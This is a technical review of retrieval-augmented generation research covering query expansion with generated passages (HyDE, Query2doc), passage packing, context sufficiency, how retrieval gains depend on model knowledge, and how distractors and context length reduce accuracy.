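Gao and colleagues argue that turning a passage into a vector filters out many of its false details, because the vector mostly keeps the subject and the type of text.

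*Query2doc* (Wang, Yang and Wei, 2023) adds a generated passage to the question instead of averaging vectors. For BM25, it repeats the question five times so that the longer passage doesn't outweigh it. Given the *Monk* query, the model wrote a passage naming "It's a Jungle Out There" and Randy Newman. In the worked example, suppose "jungle" occurs in 2,000 passages and "Newman" in 500. Adding those two words to the query would raise the theme passage's score from 17.5 to 31.3 and leave the choir passage at 20.9. The generated text also misdated the song's first use on the show by a year, which would matter in an answer but hardly matters in a query.

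A query that includes a generated passage still needs to include the question. On a 2019 web search test, BM25 scored 51.2 with the question alone, 48.7 with the generated passage alone and 66.2 with both. The score is out of 100 and rises when relevant passages appear nearer the top of the first ten results. Passages from a 1.3-billion-parameter model raised BM25's score only to 52.0, while those from two 175-billion-parameter versions raised it to 63.5 and 66.2. Generating the passage took more than two seconds per question.

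### When generated queries fail

Generated text helps weak search methods much more than strong ones. Sun and Surdeanu (2026), in *Query Expansion Is More Than Generation*, applied HyDE to BGE, a strong retriever, and searched with the generated passage alone. The table compares that result with those of Gao and colleagues and the Query2doc study, all on the 2019 test.

| Search method | Generated text | Question alone | With generated text |
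|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, not trained on labelled searches | HyDE | 44.5 | 61.3 |
| BM25 | Query2doc | 51.2 | 66.2 |
| Contriever, trained on labelled searches | HyDE | 62.1 | 67.4 |
| BGE | HyDE, passage alone | 67.7 | 66.9 |
| E5, trained on labelled searches | Query2doc | 74.3 | 74.9 |

Sun and Surdeanu also used a much smaller generator, Qwen3-8B, so the BGE row isn't a perfect comparison. But the overall pattern fits the trade-off that *InfiniSearch* (2026) describes, in which generated text helps weaker retrievers find more relevant passages but adds noise that makes it harder to rank the best passages first.

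Part of the problem is how much weight the generated text gets. Over 14 varied test collections, HyDE lowered BGE's average score from 53.9 to 48.9. When Sun and Surdeanu kept the question's vector $\mathbf{q}$ and gave the generated passage's vector $\mathbf{z}$ a weight of only $\alpha = 0.15$,

$$\hat{\mathbf{q}} = \text{normalize}\big((1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{q} + \alpha\,\mathbf{z}\big)$$

the same passages raised the score to 54.9. At that weight, a generated passage can reverse the order of two results only if it favours the lower one by more than 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 times the margin by which the question favours the other.

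Whether generated text helps search also depends on what the generator knows. Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (*LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, 2025) sorted search questions by whether the generator could answer them. On real web searches with BM25, passages written by Llama 3 8B raised the score by 4.0 points when the model knew the answer and lowered it by 1.1 when it didn't. The harm came mainly from "what" and "who" questions, where a wrong passage tends to contain wrong names, which search methods weight heavily. On "how" questions, generated text helped even when the model didn't know the answer. Merely rewording the question never did worse than the original in this test, since rewording requires little knowledge of the answer.

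Ambiguous questions cause a different failure. Gao and colleagues' averaging assumes that a question has one meaning. Abe and colleagues tested questions about names shared by several people or things, and ranked the meanings by how often people view their Wikipedia pages. Generated text generally helped or did no harm for the most popular meanings, but the benefit shrank for rarer ones. For "Who played Annie?", a generated passage about the 1982 film would steer the search towards that film. *Ruling Out to Rule In* (2026) describes the same risk in medicine, where a model can generate text based on a plausible but wrong diagnosis and nothing in the method counteracts it.

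Standard tests may overstate the value of generated queries if these work best when the model already knows the answer. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) checked this on three fact-checking datasets in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*. They used a model to detect whether a generated passage contained a sentence that followed from the test's own evidence. On FEVER, which covers Wikipedia facts, GPT-4o-mini produced such a sentence for 83.5% of claims with HyDE. HyDE's first five results contained 40.0% of the evidence for those claims and 23.4% for the rest. Searching with the claim alone found 26.8% of the evidence across all claims.

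Yoon and colleagues conclude that generated queries may do little for new or obscure subjects. The comparison somewhat overstates the case, because the 26.8% covers all claims, while the 23.4% covers only those for which the model couldn't write the evidence. Those claims may also be harder for ordinary search, so the lower figure doesn't prove that HyDE made the searches worse. Abe and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they compare the same questions with and without generated text.

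Searching with generated passages can help or hurt when a question requires several facts. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes a question that refers to a borough only as the place where the 1918 film *The Soul of Buddha* was shot. HyDE correctly generated the name "Fort Lee, New Jersey", which gave the search a name to match and raised the ranking score from 0.22 to 0.61. But one of its three generated passages contained invented details. A reranker could filter out the bad results that such passages bring in, but a setup without one was liable to pass them on.

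Text generated for a search also has to resemble the text in the collection. *AstroGenesis* (2026), a research assistant for astrophysicists, searches passages from the body of papers, but HyDE generates text that reads like an abstract. For queries about a single paper, HyDE found no more of the right papers than the plain query did and ranked them significantly lower. It did find more of the relevant papers when a query needed several. The deployed system searches with the plain query.

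### Fitting passages into the prompt

The reader model receives only the passages that fit the token budget, the space set aside for retrieved text. The simplest method adds passages in order of score until the budget runs out. Laitenberger and colleagues found that putting the chosen passages back in document order raised GPT-4o's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about very long documents from 87.8% to 93.1%, with 30,000 tokens of retrieved text. The text was the same in both cases, so only the order can explain the difference. When a document was short enough to fit in full, at 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, giving GPT-4o the whole document beat every retrieval method they tried.

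In *Recall Is Not Enough*, Bala (2026) measured how often packing loses the answer by checking whether the answer's exact words were still in the packed text. Researchers usually judge search by recall, the share of needed documents that appear in the results, but the reader model receives only what remains after packing. The test used HotpotQA, whose questions mostly require facts from two documents, with a 3-billion-parameter reader and a budget of 160 tokens, or about 120 words.

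Average F1 was 0.596 when the packed text contained the answer and 0.123 when it didn't. F1 correlated more strongly with the presence of the answer (0.50) than with recall (0.31). Even when search had found every needed document, packing dropped the answer 27% of the time. F1 was 0.20 in those cases, against 0.61 when packing kept the answer. In a minority of the 27%, the text still stated the answer in different words.

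Some of this correlation is built in, since a test that rewards matching words will favour readers that have the words in front of them. Bala's experiments with different packing methods provide better evidence:

- **Adding passages by score** until the budget ran out gave an F1 of 0.400.
- **Choosing varied passages** that covered more of the question's words and drew on more documents gave 0.451, with slightly fewer tokens.
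- **Compressing the passages** by deleting less important tokens gave 0.326. The share of prompts containing the answer was 24 points lower than with the varied passages.

On another set of questions, the improved method fit more of the needed documents into the prompt but didn't include the answer more often, and F1 stayed the same. Its advantage over adding passages by score held for readers of up to 32 billion parameters. Losses are more likely with such a tight budget than in a system with room for thousands of tokens, but a larger budget also leaves room for more distractors.

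### When the text is sufficient

A passage can contain the answer's words without supporting the answer. If someone was born in Paris, a passage saying that their sister lives there doesn't show where they were born. Joren and colleagues therefore ask whether the context is sufficient, which they define as containing enough information to make some answer to the question plausible.

"Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. A sufficient passage only has to support a plausible answer, so it can contain a wrong fact, and a system can judge it before anyone knows the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one example, agreed with human judgments on 93% of 115 difficult cases, compared with 81% for checking whether the text contained the known answer.

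Joren and colleagues then measured the percentage of those 115 cases in which models answered correctly, declined to answer, or answered incorrectly.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
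| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

Better retrieval alone wouldn't have fixed every error, since the models still gave wrong answers in 3–25% of the cases with sufficient text. With insufficient text, they declined to answer at least half the time but were wrong in 15–40% of cases. Only 52 cases had insufficient text, so one answer moves the percentages for that group by about two points. The models date from 2024.

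Models seem more willing to answer when they have some text, whether or not it is good enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro declined all of them without it and 18.6% with it. The text is also often insufficient. Only 77% of questions in FreshQA had sufficient text, even though its creators chose the supporting web pages by hand. In MuSiQue, whose questions combine several facts, the figure was 45%.

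Models can answer correctly even when the retrieved text is insufficient. On HotpotQA, the four models reported in detail answered 38–60% of questions correctly with insufficient text, compared with 64–72% with sufficient text. Some of these answers were lucky guesses, such as on yes-or-no questions. In others, the model combined the text with its parametric knowledge. One question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in *Married... with Children*. The retrieved text lists the film's actresses but not their television roles, so it helps a model that remembers the television role but not who was in the film. Text that doesn't answer an ambiguous question can also help by showing which meaning the user intended.

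Joren and colleagues think that most of these correct answers came from facts the models learned in training. But some correct answers on insufficient text remained after they removed the questions that the models got right without any text, so the text contributed something. A system that refused to answer whenever the text was insufficient would lose many correct answers. Combining the sufficiency judgment with the model's own confidence worked better. Among the questions the models answered, it raised the share of correct answers by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma.

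### Can small readers use the right passage?

Pandey tested five models, from 360 million to 8 billion parameters, on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Pandey also gave four of them, those with up to 7 billion parameters, oracle context, in which a passage containing the answer came first among the results. This oracle test covered the 756 questions for which the collection had such a passage. Pandey sorted the questions by whether each model could answer them closed-book, so the results give repair and break rates directly.

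| Model size (parameters) | Right closed-book | Dense retrieval: repair / break | Change in accuracy | Oracle passage: repair / break | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 9.0% | 4.6% / 64.0% | −1.6 points | 10.0% / 57.0% | +4.0 points |
| 3 billion | 13.6% | 6.2% / 53.6% | −1.9 points | 12.8% / 45.6% | +4.9 points |
| 7 billion | 18.5% | 8.0% / 51.2% | −3.0 points | 14.6% / 41.6% | +4.2 points |

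The 360-million-parameter model corrected none of its wrong answers with either ordinary retrieval or oracle passages, which contain the answer. Retrieval raises accuracy only when a model's closed-book accuracy is below a break-even point. For the 7-billion-parameter model, that point is about 14% with ordinary retrieval and 26% with oracle passages. Its closed-book accuracy was 18.5%, so ordinary retrieval hurt and oracle passages helped. Llama 3.1 8B was tested only with ordinary retrieved passages, which lowered its accuracy from 24.0% to about 17% on 200 questions.

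The most common failure was an answer with no meaningful overlap with the passage. In other cases, the model took the wrong name from the passage. When asked who directed *Schindler's List*, the 3-billion-parameter model answered "Liam Neeson", who stars in the film. The 7-billion-parameter model declined to answer in 24% of its failures, even though the passage contained the answer. In a smaller test with ordinary retrieved passages, telling the 3-billion-parameter model to use the text only if it helped made almost no difference. Its accuracy was 12.5%, compared with 12.0% under the standard instruction and 19.5% with no text.

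These figures probably understate what small models can do. The scoring required an exact match, and counting longer or partly matching answers would raise the 7-billion-parameter model's repair rate from 14.6% to about 21%. Pandey also chose the oracle passages because they contained the answer's words, and some mention them only in passing, so an oracle passage doesn't always provide sufficient context. Retrieval raised the accuracy of the same Llama 3.1 8B in the earlier experiment by Kashani Motlagh and colleagues, but Pandey's collection covered so little of Wikipedia that most searches returned nothing useful.

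Bala's results support the same conclusion. The reader was Qwen2.5-3B, the same 3-billion-parameter model that Pandey used. When search found all the needed documents and the answer was still in the text after packing, the model gave exactly the right answer about half the time, compared with 12.8% for Pandey's unknown questions. Bala's figure includes questions the model could already answer, but its closed-book accuracy was around 14%, so those can't account for most of the gap. Another difference is that Bala's documents were the ones HotpotQA's creators built the questions from, so they stated the facts that lead to the answer. A passage that explains why something is the answer seems to help a small reader much more than one that merely contains the answer.

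## How much does the benefit depend on what the model already knows?

Retrieval can't improve an answer that is already right, so it should help most with facts the model doesn't know. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022) found this pattern by comparing questions about famous and obscure subjects. Later experiments found that retrieval can supply missing facts only if the collection being searched contains them, and that a model can also benefit from retrieved text that was in its training data.

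### Famous and obscure subjects

Mallen and colleagues built a test called PopQA by turning 16 kinds of facts from Wikidata, a public database, into about 14,000 questions, such as who directed a given film or where a given person was born. They used the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page to estimate how much the web discusses it. Ten models, from 1.3 billion parameters up to GPT-3, answered the questions first with no added text and then with one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph.

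On the 4,000 questions about the least-viewed subjects, model size made little difference without retrieval. Open models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters got 15% and 16% right, and the strongest version of GPT-3 got 19%. With retrieval, a model with only 2.7 billion parameters scored higher than GPT-3 did without it. On popular subjects, GPT-3 did as well or better without the retrieved paragraph.

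The table sorts GPT-3's answers to all the questions by whether they were right without and with the paragraph.

| GPT-3's answers | Share of questions | Paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 24% | 83% |
| Wrong without it, right with it | 17% | 88% |
| Right without it, wrong with it | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong both times | 49% | 11% |

Retrieval raised GPT-3's accuracy from 34% to 41%. It corrected 26% of the answers that were wrong without it and spoiled 29% of those that were right, so at these rates it helps overall only when closed-book accuracy is below about 47%. Accuracy is more likely to be above that level on questions about famous subjects, because GPT-3 can answer more of them without retrieval. When retrieval spoiled an answer, the retrieved paragraph seldom contained the correct one, so most of the harm came from failed searches.

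The search also failed on most of the questions that GPT-3 got wrong both times. Obscure facts are hard to find as well as to memorise. Pandey searched the collection covering about 2% of English Wikipedia for answers to 500 PopQA questions, and no search method found a passage with the answer to any of them.

### What larger models have changed

Mallen and colleagues expected that larger models would not extend reliable knowledge far into obscure subjects. Models have since grown much larger, and they know more facts about obscure subjects. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with every tenfold increase in size.

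One of Li's examples is an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o knew the contest existed but invented the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones. By April 2026, several models could list challenges from multiple years. But even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably name both the field and one real work of a researcher with 10 to 50 citations.

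Across 100 open models with known release dates, newer models recalled obscure facts no better than older ones of the same size. Accuracy changed by 0.13 points per month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li explains that a model has to store such facts because it can't work them out. Storing a founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about nine bits, and better training methods don't reduce that number. A small model released this year may therefore reason far better than an old one of the same size but still need retrieval just as often for obscure facts.

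Estimates of how much models don't know vary widely. The strongest models had stored nearly all of the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, but *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports that five open models of 8 to 120 billion parameters didn't know 67–93% of 791,060 obscure facts in Arabic and English. The second study used more obscure facts and smaller models, and its test required a model to produce the fact. Reasoning did little to help those five models. At least 98.8% of the reasoning tokens they used on unknown facts led to a wrong answer.

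Retrieval can also help with facts that a model has stored but has trouble recalling. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, the strongest models had stored obscure facts less often than popular ones by only a few points, but the gap in recalling them without help often exceeded 25 points.

### Answers that no model could have learned

Wikipedia page views only hint at what a model knows. Sriram, Nagrecha and Gao (2026), in *TILES*, used a more direct method and sorted tasks by where the answer could come from. Tessera Labs, the company behind the study, builds AI agents that help large firms move from one generation of business software to the next, mostly software from the German company SAP. The test has 42 tasks in three groups:

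- **Contamination-proof:** the answer exists only in the client's own systems. For example, a task may ask which field in one of the client's databases corresponds to a field in another.
- **Public:** the answer is in public documentation, such as how SAP's standard sales tables relate to each other, so a model may have trained on it.
- **Control:** the prompt contains everything the model needs, such as a table with badly formed rows to clean up.

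Each model did every task five times with the prompt alone and five times with 25 retrieved passages. The passages came from a curated collection that included SAP's notes, tables matching the client's fields across systems, and entries by practitioners. Three other models graded open-ended answers against a list of required claims, and two of the three had to agree on each claim.

| Task group | Tasks | Accuracy with the prompt alone | Gain from retrieval |
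|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination-proof | 14 | about 23% | 64.3 points |
| Public | 17 | about 63% | 18.1 points |
| Control | 11 | about 96% | 0.5 points |
| All | 42 | 58.3% | 28.9 points |

The 63% is calculated from the paper's other averages and isn't reported directly. It means retrieval closed about half of the remaining gap on tasks whose answers were already public. A fact can be public and still be missing from a model's weights or hard for the model to recall.

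One task, for example, involved a table called MSEG. In SAP's older software, custom programs could write records into the table. In the new version, MSEG is only a view of another table, so programs can still read from it, but anything they write to it is lost without an error. Without retrieval, a model reviewing such a program could explain the code correctly but miss that it no longer worked. With SAP's notes in the input, the same model pointed out the lost data and proposed the right fix.

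Sriram and colleagues argue that graders weren't simply rewarding longer answers, because scores on control tasks barely rose. But the models already scored about 96% on those tasks, so no effect could have raised their scores by more than about 4 points.

| Model | Prompt alone | With retrieval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.9% | 90.3% | 24.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.0% | 89.9% | 26.9 |
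| GPT-5.4 | 59.6% | 89.3% | 29.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.1% | 84.4% | 25.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.7% | 81.9% | 38.2 |

Haiku, the weakest model, gained the most from retrieval, mainly because it started furthest from a perfect score. Retrieval closed between 62% and 74% of that distance for every model, and reduced the gap between the best and worst models from 22 points to 8.

On one set of six tasks, which involved modelling and cleaning manufacturing data, Opus 4.8 scored 98.8% with the prompt alone and 90.8% with retrieval, while the other four models improved. None of the tasks depended on private facts. Sriram and colleagues think the passages distracted a model that already knew the answers. That is plausible, but with only six tasks, a single task failing about half the time could account for the 8-point drop.

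An agent that searched one section of the same collection, instead of all of it, gained 26.6 points on average. On the MSEG task it first scored about 6%, because its search ranked a broad finance document above the specific notes it needed. After the researchers moved those notes into their own section, the score rose to about 72%.

The study's main weakness is its scope. All 42 tasks come from one client, and one company made the benchmark, the collection and the agent. The tasks are confidential, so nobody else can repeat the test. The collection also directly answered some of the private tasks. The 64.3-point gain is therefore closer to what retrieval can add when someone has already written down the right facts than to what an average company would see.

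### Medical questions, where retrieval added little

Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*. They tested five open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten sets of medical questions. They used four search methods on each of four collections: 16.2 million abstracts from the research database PubMed, medical textbooks, Yahoo Answers, and doctors' replies on the health website HealthCareMagic. The model received the top five results.

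On the three multiple-choice sets, retrieval mostly lowered accuracy. The last column gives the range across the four collections.

| Model | No retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75.7% | 68.6–72.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 77.3–80.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.3% | 79.7–81.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.4% | 82.3–86.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.6% | 84.0–84.9% |

The other seven sets had open-ended questions. The researchers scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an answer's wording and word order match those of a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Averaged over the seven sets, the best collection raised a model's score by at most 1.2 points.

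This may be partly because the models already knew most of the answers. They got 76–86% of the multiple-choice questions right without help, so they had many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. But if that were the only reason, Mistral, the weakest model, should have benefited most, as Haiku did in the business tasks, and it lost the most.

Another explanation, which the results by question set support, is that the collections didn't contain the answers. The one clear gain came on BioASQ, a set of expert questions about the research literature, with PubMed as the collection. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 21.7 to 27.4, and the 70B version from 21.9 to 29.0. BioASQ has only 80 questions, but they match their collection more clearly than the questions in the other sets do. By contrast, someone else's conversation with a doctor is unlikely to answer an exam question about a particular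 patient.

The scoring probably hid some gains on the open-ended questions. Many of the reference answers are informal replies from doctors, and a correct answer in different words gets a low score. Without retrieval, the average scores of the five models differed by only 1.3 points, although the largest had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest. A measure that barely separates those models can't be expected to detect a modest benefit from retrieval. This doesn't explain the multiple-choice results, where the wording of an answer doesn't affect the score.

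Nourbakhsh and colleagues favour a different explanation, that models make poor use of evidence. They tested it on 100 yes/no/maybe research questions, chosen because a judge model rated the information returned by every search method as sufficient. Without retrieval, the models got 38–46% right. With passages from keyword search, Llama 3.1 70B rose from 41% to 66% and the 8B version from 41% to 58%, but Qwen2.5 72B slipped from 38% to 35%. Neither of the two Qwen models improved with any search method.

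So some models failed to use good evidence, and size didn't determine which ones. But the Llama models that gained little or lost accuracy on the exam questions gained 17 and 25 points here, where the passages were relevant. For them, at least, the larger problem seems to be that the exam passages lacked the answers. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't directly measure whether models used the evidence.

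### Rereading the training data

Nobody outside the developers knows exactly what text a commercial model was trained on. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* avoids this problem by training models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. The models could then search collections of up to 20 billion tokens. Some collections held the model's own training data, and others held text from the same source that was not used in training.

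For the models with at least 728 million parameters, searching their own training data gave 72–92% of the benefit of searching new text. Training had left most of that data imperfectly stored or hard to recall, and retrieving it made it usable. The advantage of new text was largest for models trained on little data and mostly disappeared as training data grew.

The researchers fitted the following formula to the gain from retrieval:

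$$\text{gain} = \frac{C\,\log(1+\eta r)}{n^{\delta}\,s^{\zeta}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of parameters in billions, $s$ is the number of training tokens per parameter divided by ten, and $r$ is the size of the collection in billions of tokens. $C$ and $\eta$ are constants fitted to each test. If $\delta$ is positive, the gain shrinks as models grow, and if $\zeta$ is positive, it shrinks as they are trained on more text per parameter. Because of the logarithm, each equal increase in the size of the collection adds less than the one before. In the experiments, the median model reached 91% of its largest gain once the collection held one token per parameter.

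The sign of $\delta$ depends on how one measures the gain. When the researchers measured the probability the model gave the right answer, smaller models with less training gained more on seven of nine tests. When they measured accuracy on the six multiple-choice tests, larger models with more training gained more on all six. A passage about planets might make the right answer, "Mars", more probable for a small model, but if it raises "Venus" and "Jupiter" just as much, the model's choice won't improve. Larger models apparently used the passage better to tell the options apart.

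In *NanoKnow* (2026), adding a passage with the answer multiplied accuracy on Natural Questions by 2.4 for the smallest models and by 1.9 for the largest. A smaller ratio can still be a larger gain in points. For example, a rise from 20% to 38% is a factor of 1.9 and a gain of 18 points, while a rise from 10% to 24% is a factor of 2.4 but a gain of 14 points.

Retrieval helped on the factual questions in Natural Questions and SimpleQA but made little difference on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On the two factual sets, it mostly made the right answer more probable, while the share of exactly right answers hardly changed overall.

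A GSM8K problem already includes the numbers it needs, and the hard part is combining them. The search returned worksheets, forum posts, product listings and dictionary pages. Occasionally a passage supplied a useful fact, such as how many pints are in a gallon, but most were off topic or repeated the problem. To check whether better search would help, the researchers put the correct answer into the search query. This improved results on SimpleQA but barely changed them on GSM8K.

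### Retrieval for reasoning tasks

Other researchers have improved reasoning scores with retrieval by changing the collection of documents being searched. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) built a collection of 639 million documents, including filtered web pages, mathematics, research papers and educational text. The table shows the percentage of questions that two Llama models answered correctly. MMLU Pro covers 14 academic and professional subjects, MATH contains competition problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

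| Test | 8B, no retrieval | 8B, retrieval | 70B, no retrieval | 70B, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 39.8 | 53.1 | 57.8 | 65.4 |
| MATH | 46.9 | 55.9 | 72.3 | 77.0 |
| GPQA, physics | 26.7 | 29.4 | 64.2 | 62.0 |
| GPQA, biology | 47.4 | 47.4 | 78.2 | 73.1 |
| GPQA, chemistry | 25.7 | 29.0 | 50.8 | 45.4 |

The 8B model is Llama 3.1 8B, the same model that lost accuracy on the medical exams, so it can use retrieved text on difficult questions when the collection suits them. Wikipedia alone raised its average over all the tests from 48.3 to 49.4 at best, while the full collection raised it to 55.1. Competition problems may also benefit more than school mathematics because solving them can require a theorem or technique that a web page explains.

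Some of the gain may come from pages that resemble the test questions. Lyu and colleagues removed paragraphs that shared more than 70% of their 13-word sequences with a question. For a comparison with Google Search, they removed any paragraph that shared even one such sequence, which lowered the score on MMLU Pro from 46.4 to 42.8. They didn't report how the stricter filter affected their own collection in that comparison, so the collection's lead over Google is hard to interpret.

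Stronger models get less from general text. Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, tested three strong models on the 2025 and 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. They compared ordinary collections and web search with reasoning traces that an older model, Gemini 2 with thinking, had written for 59,000 other problems. They also had a smaller model rewrite the traces as step-by-step procedures, key ideas, or lists of likely mistakes.

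| Added text | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 78.3% | 53.3% |
| General collections and web search | 83.3–91.7% | 63.3–80.0% | 41.7–60.0% |
| Traces in short pieces | 91.7% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Rewritten traces, best version | 93.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

The traces contain solutions to different problems, so they mostly supply methods, and an older model's methods helped newer ones. The evidence is weakest for GPT-5. Its score rose from 86.7% to 93.3%, a gain of four problems out of the 60 on the two exams, and passages from GitHub worked as well for it as unedited traces split into short pieces.

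Gemini's much larger gain may partly reflect the experiment's cap of 16,000 tokens per response. On one problem about sets of integers, Gemini got none of eight attempts right without retrieval, and every attempt stopped mid-sentence before reaching an answer. With notes on common mistakes in similar problems, it got seven of eight right. The notes may have taught it something, or they may have steered it away from dead ends so that it finished within the limit.

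## Why do extra passages lower accuracy?

Extra passages lower accuracy mostly when they contain distractors, which look relevant but don't support the correct answer. Unrelated text does much less harm, at least when the model only has to find a fact. The causes of lower accuracy are hard to separate because adding a passage changes several things at once.

A test question from Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, shows how. It asks who owned the Millennium Falcon, a spaceship in *Star Wars*, before Han Solo. One Wikipedia passage contains the answer, Lando Calrissian. Adding other passages can change four things:

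- **Length:** the input has more tokens, whatever their content.
- **Position:** the Calrissian passage may end up at the start, in the middle or next to the question.
- **Unrelated text:** the input may now include, for example, a history of Android versions.
- **Distractors:** the input may now include a passage about Solo losing the ship to thieves, which is on topic but doesn't name the earlier owner.

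Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) tested 18 models and called the fall in accuracy as inputs grow "context rot." Longer inputs usually contain more distractors too, so the term does not identify what causes the fall.

### How passages compete for attention

To predict the next token, a language model combines information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. The model gives each earlier token a score for how well it matches what the current step needs, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If the evidence has score $s^*$ and every other token $j$ has score $s_j$, the evidence keeps a share of

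$$a^* = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j} e^{\,s_j - s^*}}$$

Because the scores are exponents, a small difference in score makes a large difference in share. As a made-up example, suppose the evidence is a single token with a score of 12, dissimilar tokens score 0, and near-copies of the evidence score 11.5.

| Text added to the evidence | Share of attention left on the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1,000 dissimilar tokens | 99% |
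| 32,000 dissimilar tokens | 84% |
| 1 near-copy | 62% |
| 3 near-copies | 35% |
| 1,000,000 dissimilar tokens | 14% |

Each near-copy takes as much attention as about 99,000 dissimilar tokens. Dissimilar text also does harm, but it takes far more of it to do as much as a few near-copies. A real model has many layers, each with several attention heads that compute their own scores, so no single share of attention determines the answer.

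### Holding length fixed

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) tested this explanation on five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each input contained one statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for that code. Liu kept the input length and the position of the evidence the same and changed only the surrounding text. Neutral filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Competing filler was statements in the same form as the evidence, each giving a code for one of 51 nouns.

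The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 answered 96–100% of questions correctly with neutral filler at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, but 11–21% with competing filler of the same length. At 32,000 tokens, competing statements typically made the correct code about 117 times less probable than with the evidence alone, while neutral numbers hardly changed its probability.

Most of the drop in accuracy came from statements that contradicted the evidence by giving a different code for the same noun. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97–100% with no such statements and 25–52% with at least one. Statements about other nouns lowered accuracy little, even though they had the same form.

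These contradictions make the result less surprising. If one sentence gives the river's code as 4821 and another gives it as 7350, nothing in the input shows which is right. Even a perfect reader would have to guess, and would do about as well as these models did. Every competing input of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one such contradiction. The 11–21% therefore measures how models do when an input gives several answers to the question, and doesn't show that they fail to find an answer among similar statements.

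*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports the same split between differently labelled and nearly identical distractors. Accuracy stayed at 100% with up to 100 sentences about a differently labelled code, such as a "backup code". When one of fifty distractors matched the evidence in everything but the number, accuracy fell to 67%, and with two it fell to 33%. Guessing among the matching sentences would give 50% and 33%, and each measured accuracy comes from only about 15 attempts.

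Liu also measured attention directly, using the eight attention heads in each model that focused most on the evidence when there was no filler. Across 126,473 trials, the average share of these heads' attention that went to the evidence fell from 51–77% without filler to 17–31% with competing filler. A measure based on this share, $\log(1/a^*)$, explained 35–58% of the variation in how much probability the correct code lost, while the logarithm of the input's length explained 2–8%.

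Those figures cover inputs of 512 to 2,048 tokens, which limits how much length could matter, but length explained just as little in two models tested at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Attention explained much less, 2–10%, in inputs without contradictions. Liu didn't test whether changing the attention shares changes accuracy, so the evidence is correlational.

The study also covers only small models and one artificial task. Only the 1.5-billion-parameter model was tested with neutral filler at 32,000 tokens. Three others did as well with filler up to 4,000 tokens, but the fifth, OLMo 2 1B, fell to 91% at 2,048 tokens.

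### Does length alone hurt?

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion using tasks that require reasoning. They split school mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and simple sums into evidence and a question, and put filler between the two. They also asked the models to copy out the evidence word for word, to check that the models could still access it.

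With about 30,000 tokens of essays added as filler, Llama 3.1 8B could still find the evidence but was worse at using it. It copied the evidence perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, yet its accuracy on those problems dropped by 24.2%.

Essays might distract a model, so the researchers replaced them with whitespace. At 30,000 tokens, accuracy on every task fell by at least 7% for Llama and for Mistral 7B, another small model. In one example, the problem gave $x_1 = 100$, $x_2 = x_1$ and $x_3 = x_2 + 46$. After 25,000 spaces, the model correctly worked out that $x_2 = 100$, then wrote that $x_2$ was unknown and $x_3$ couldn't be found. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% when the researchers moved the evidence next to the question, with the spaces in front of both.

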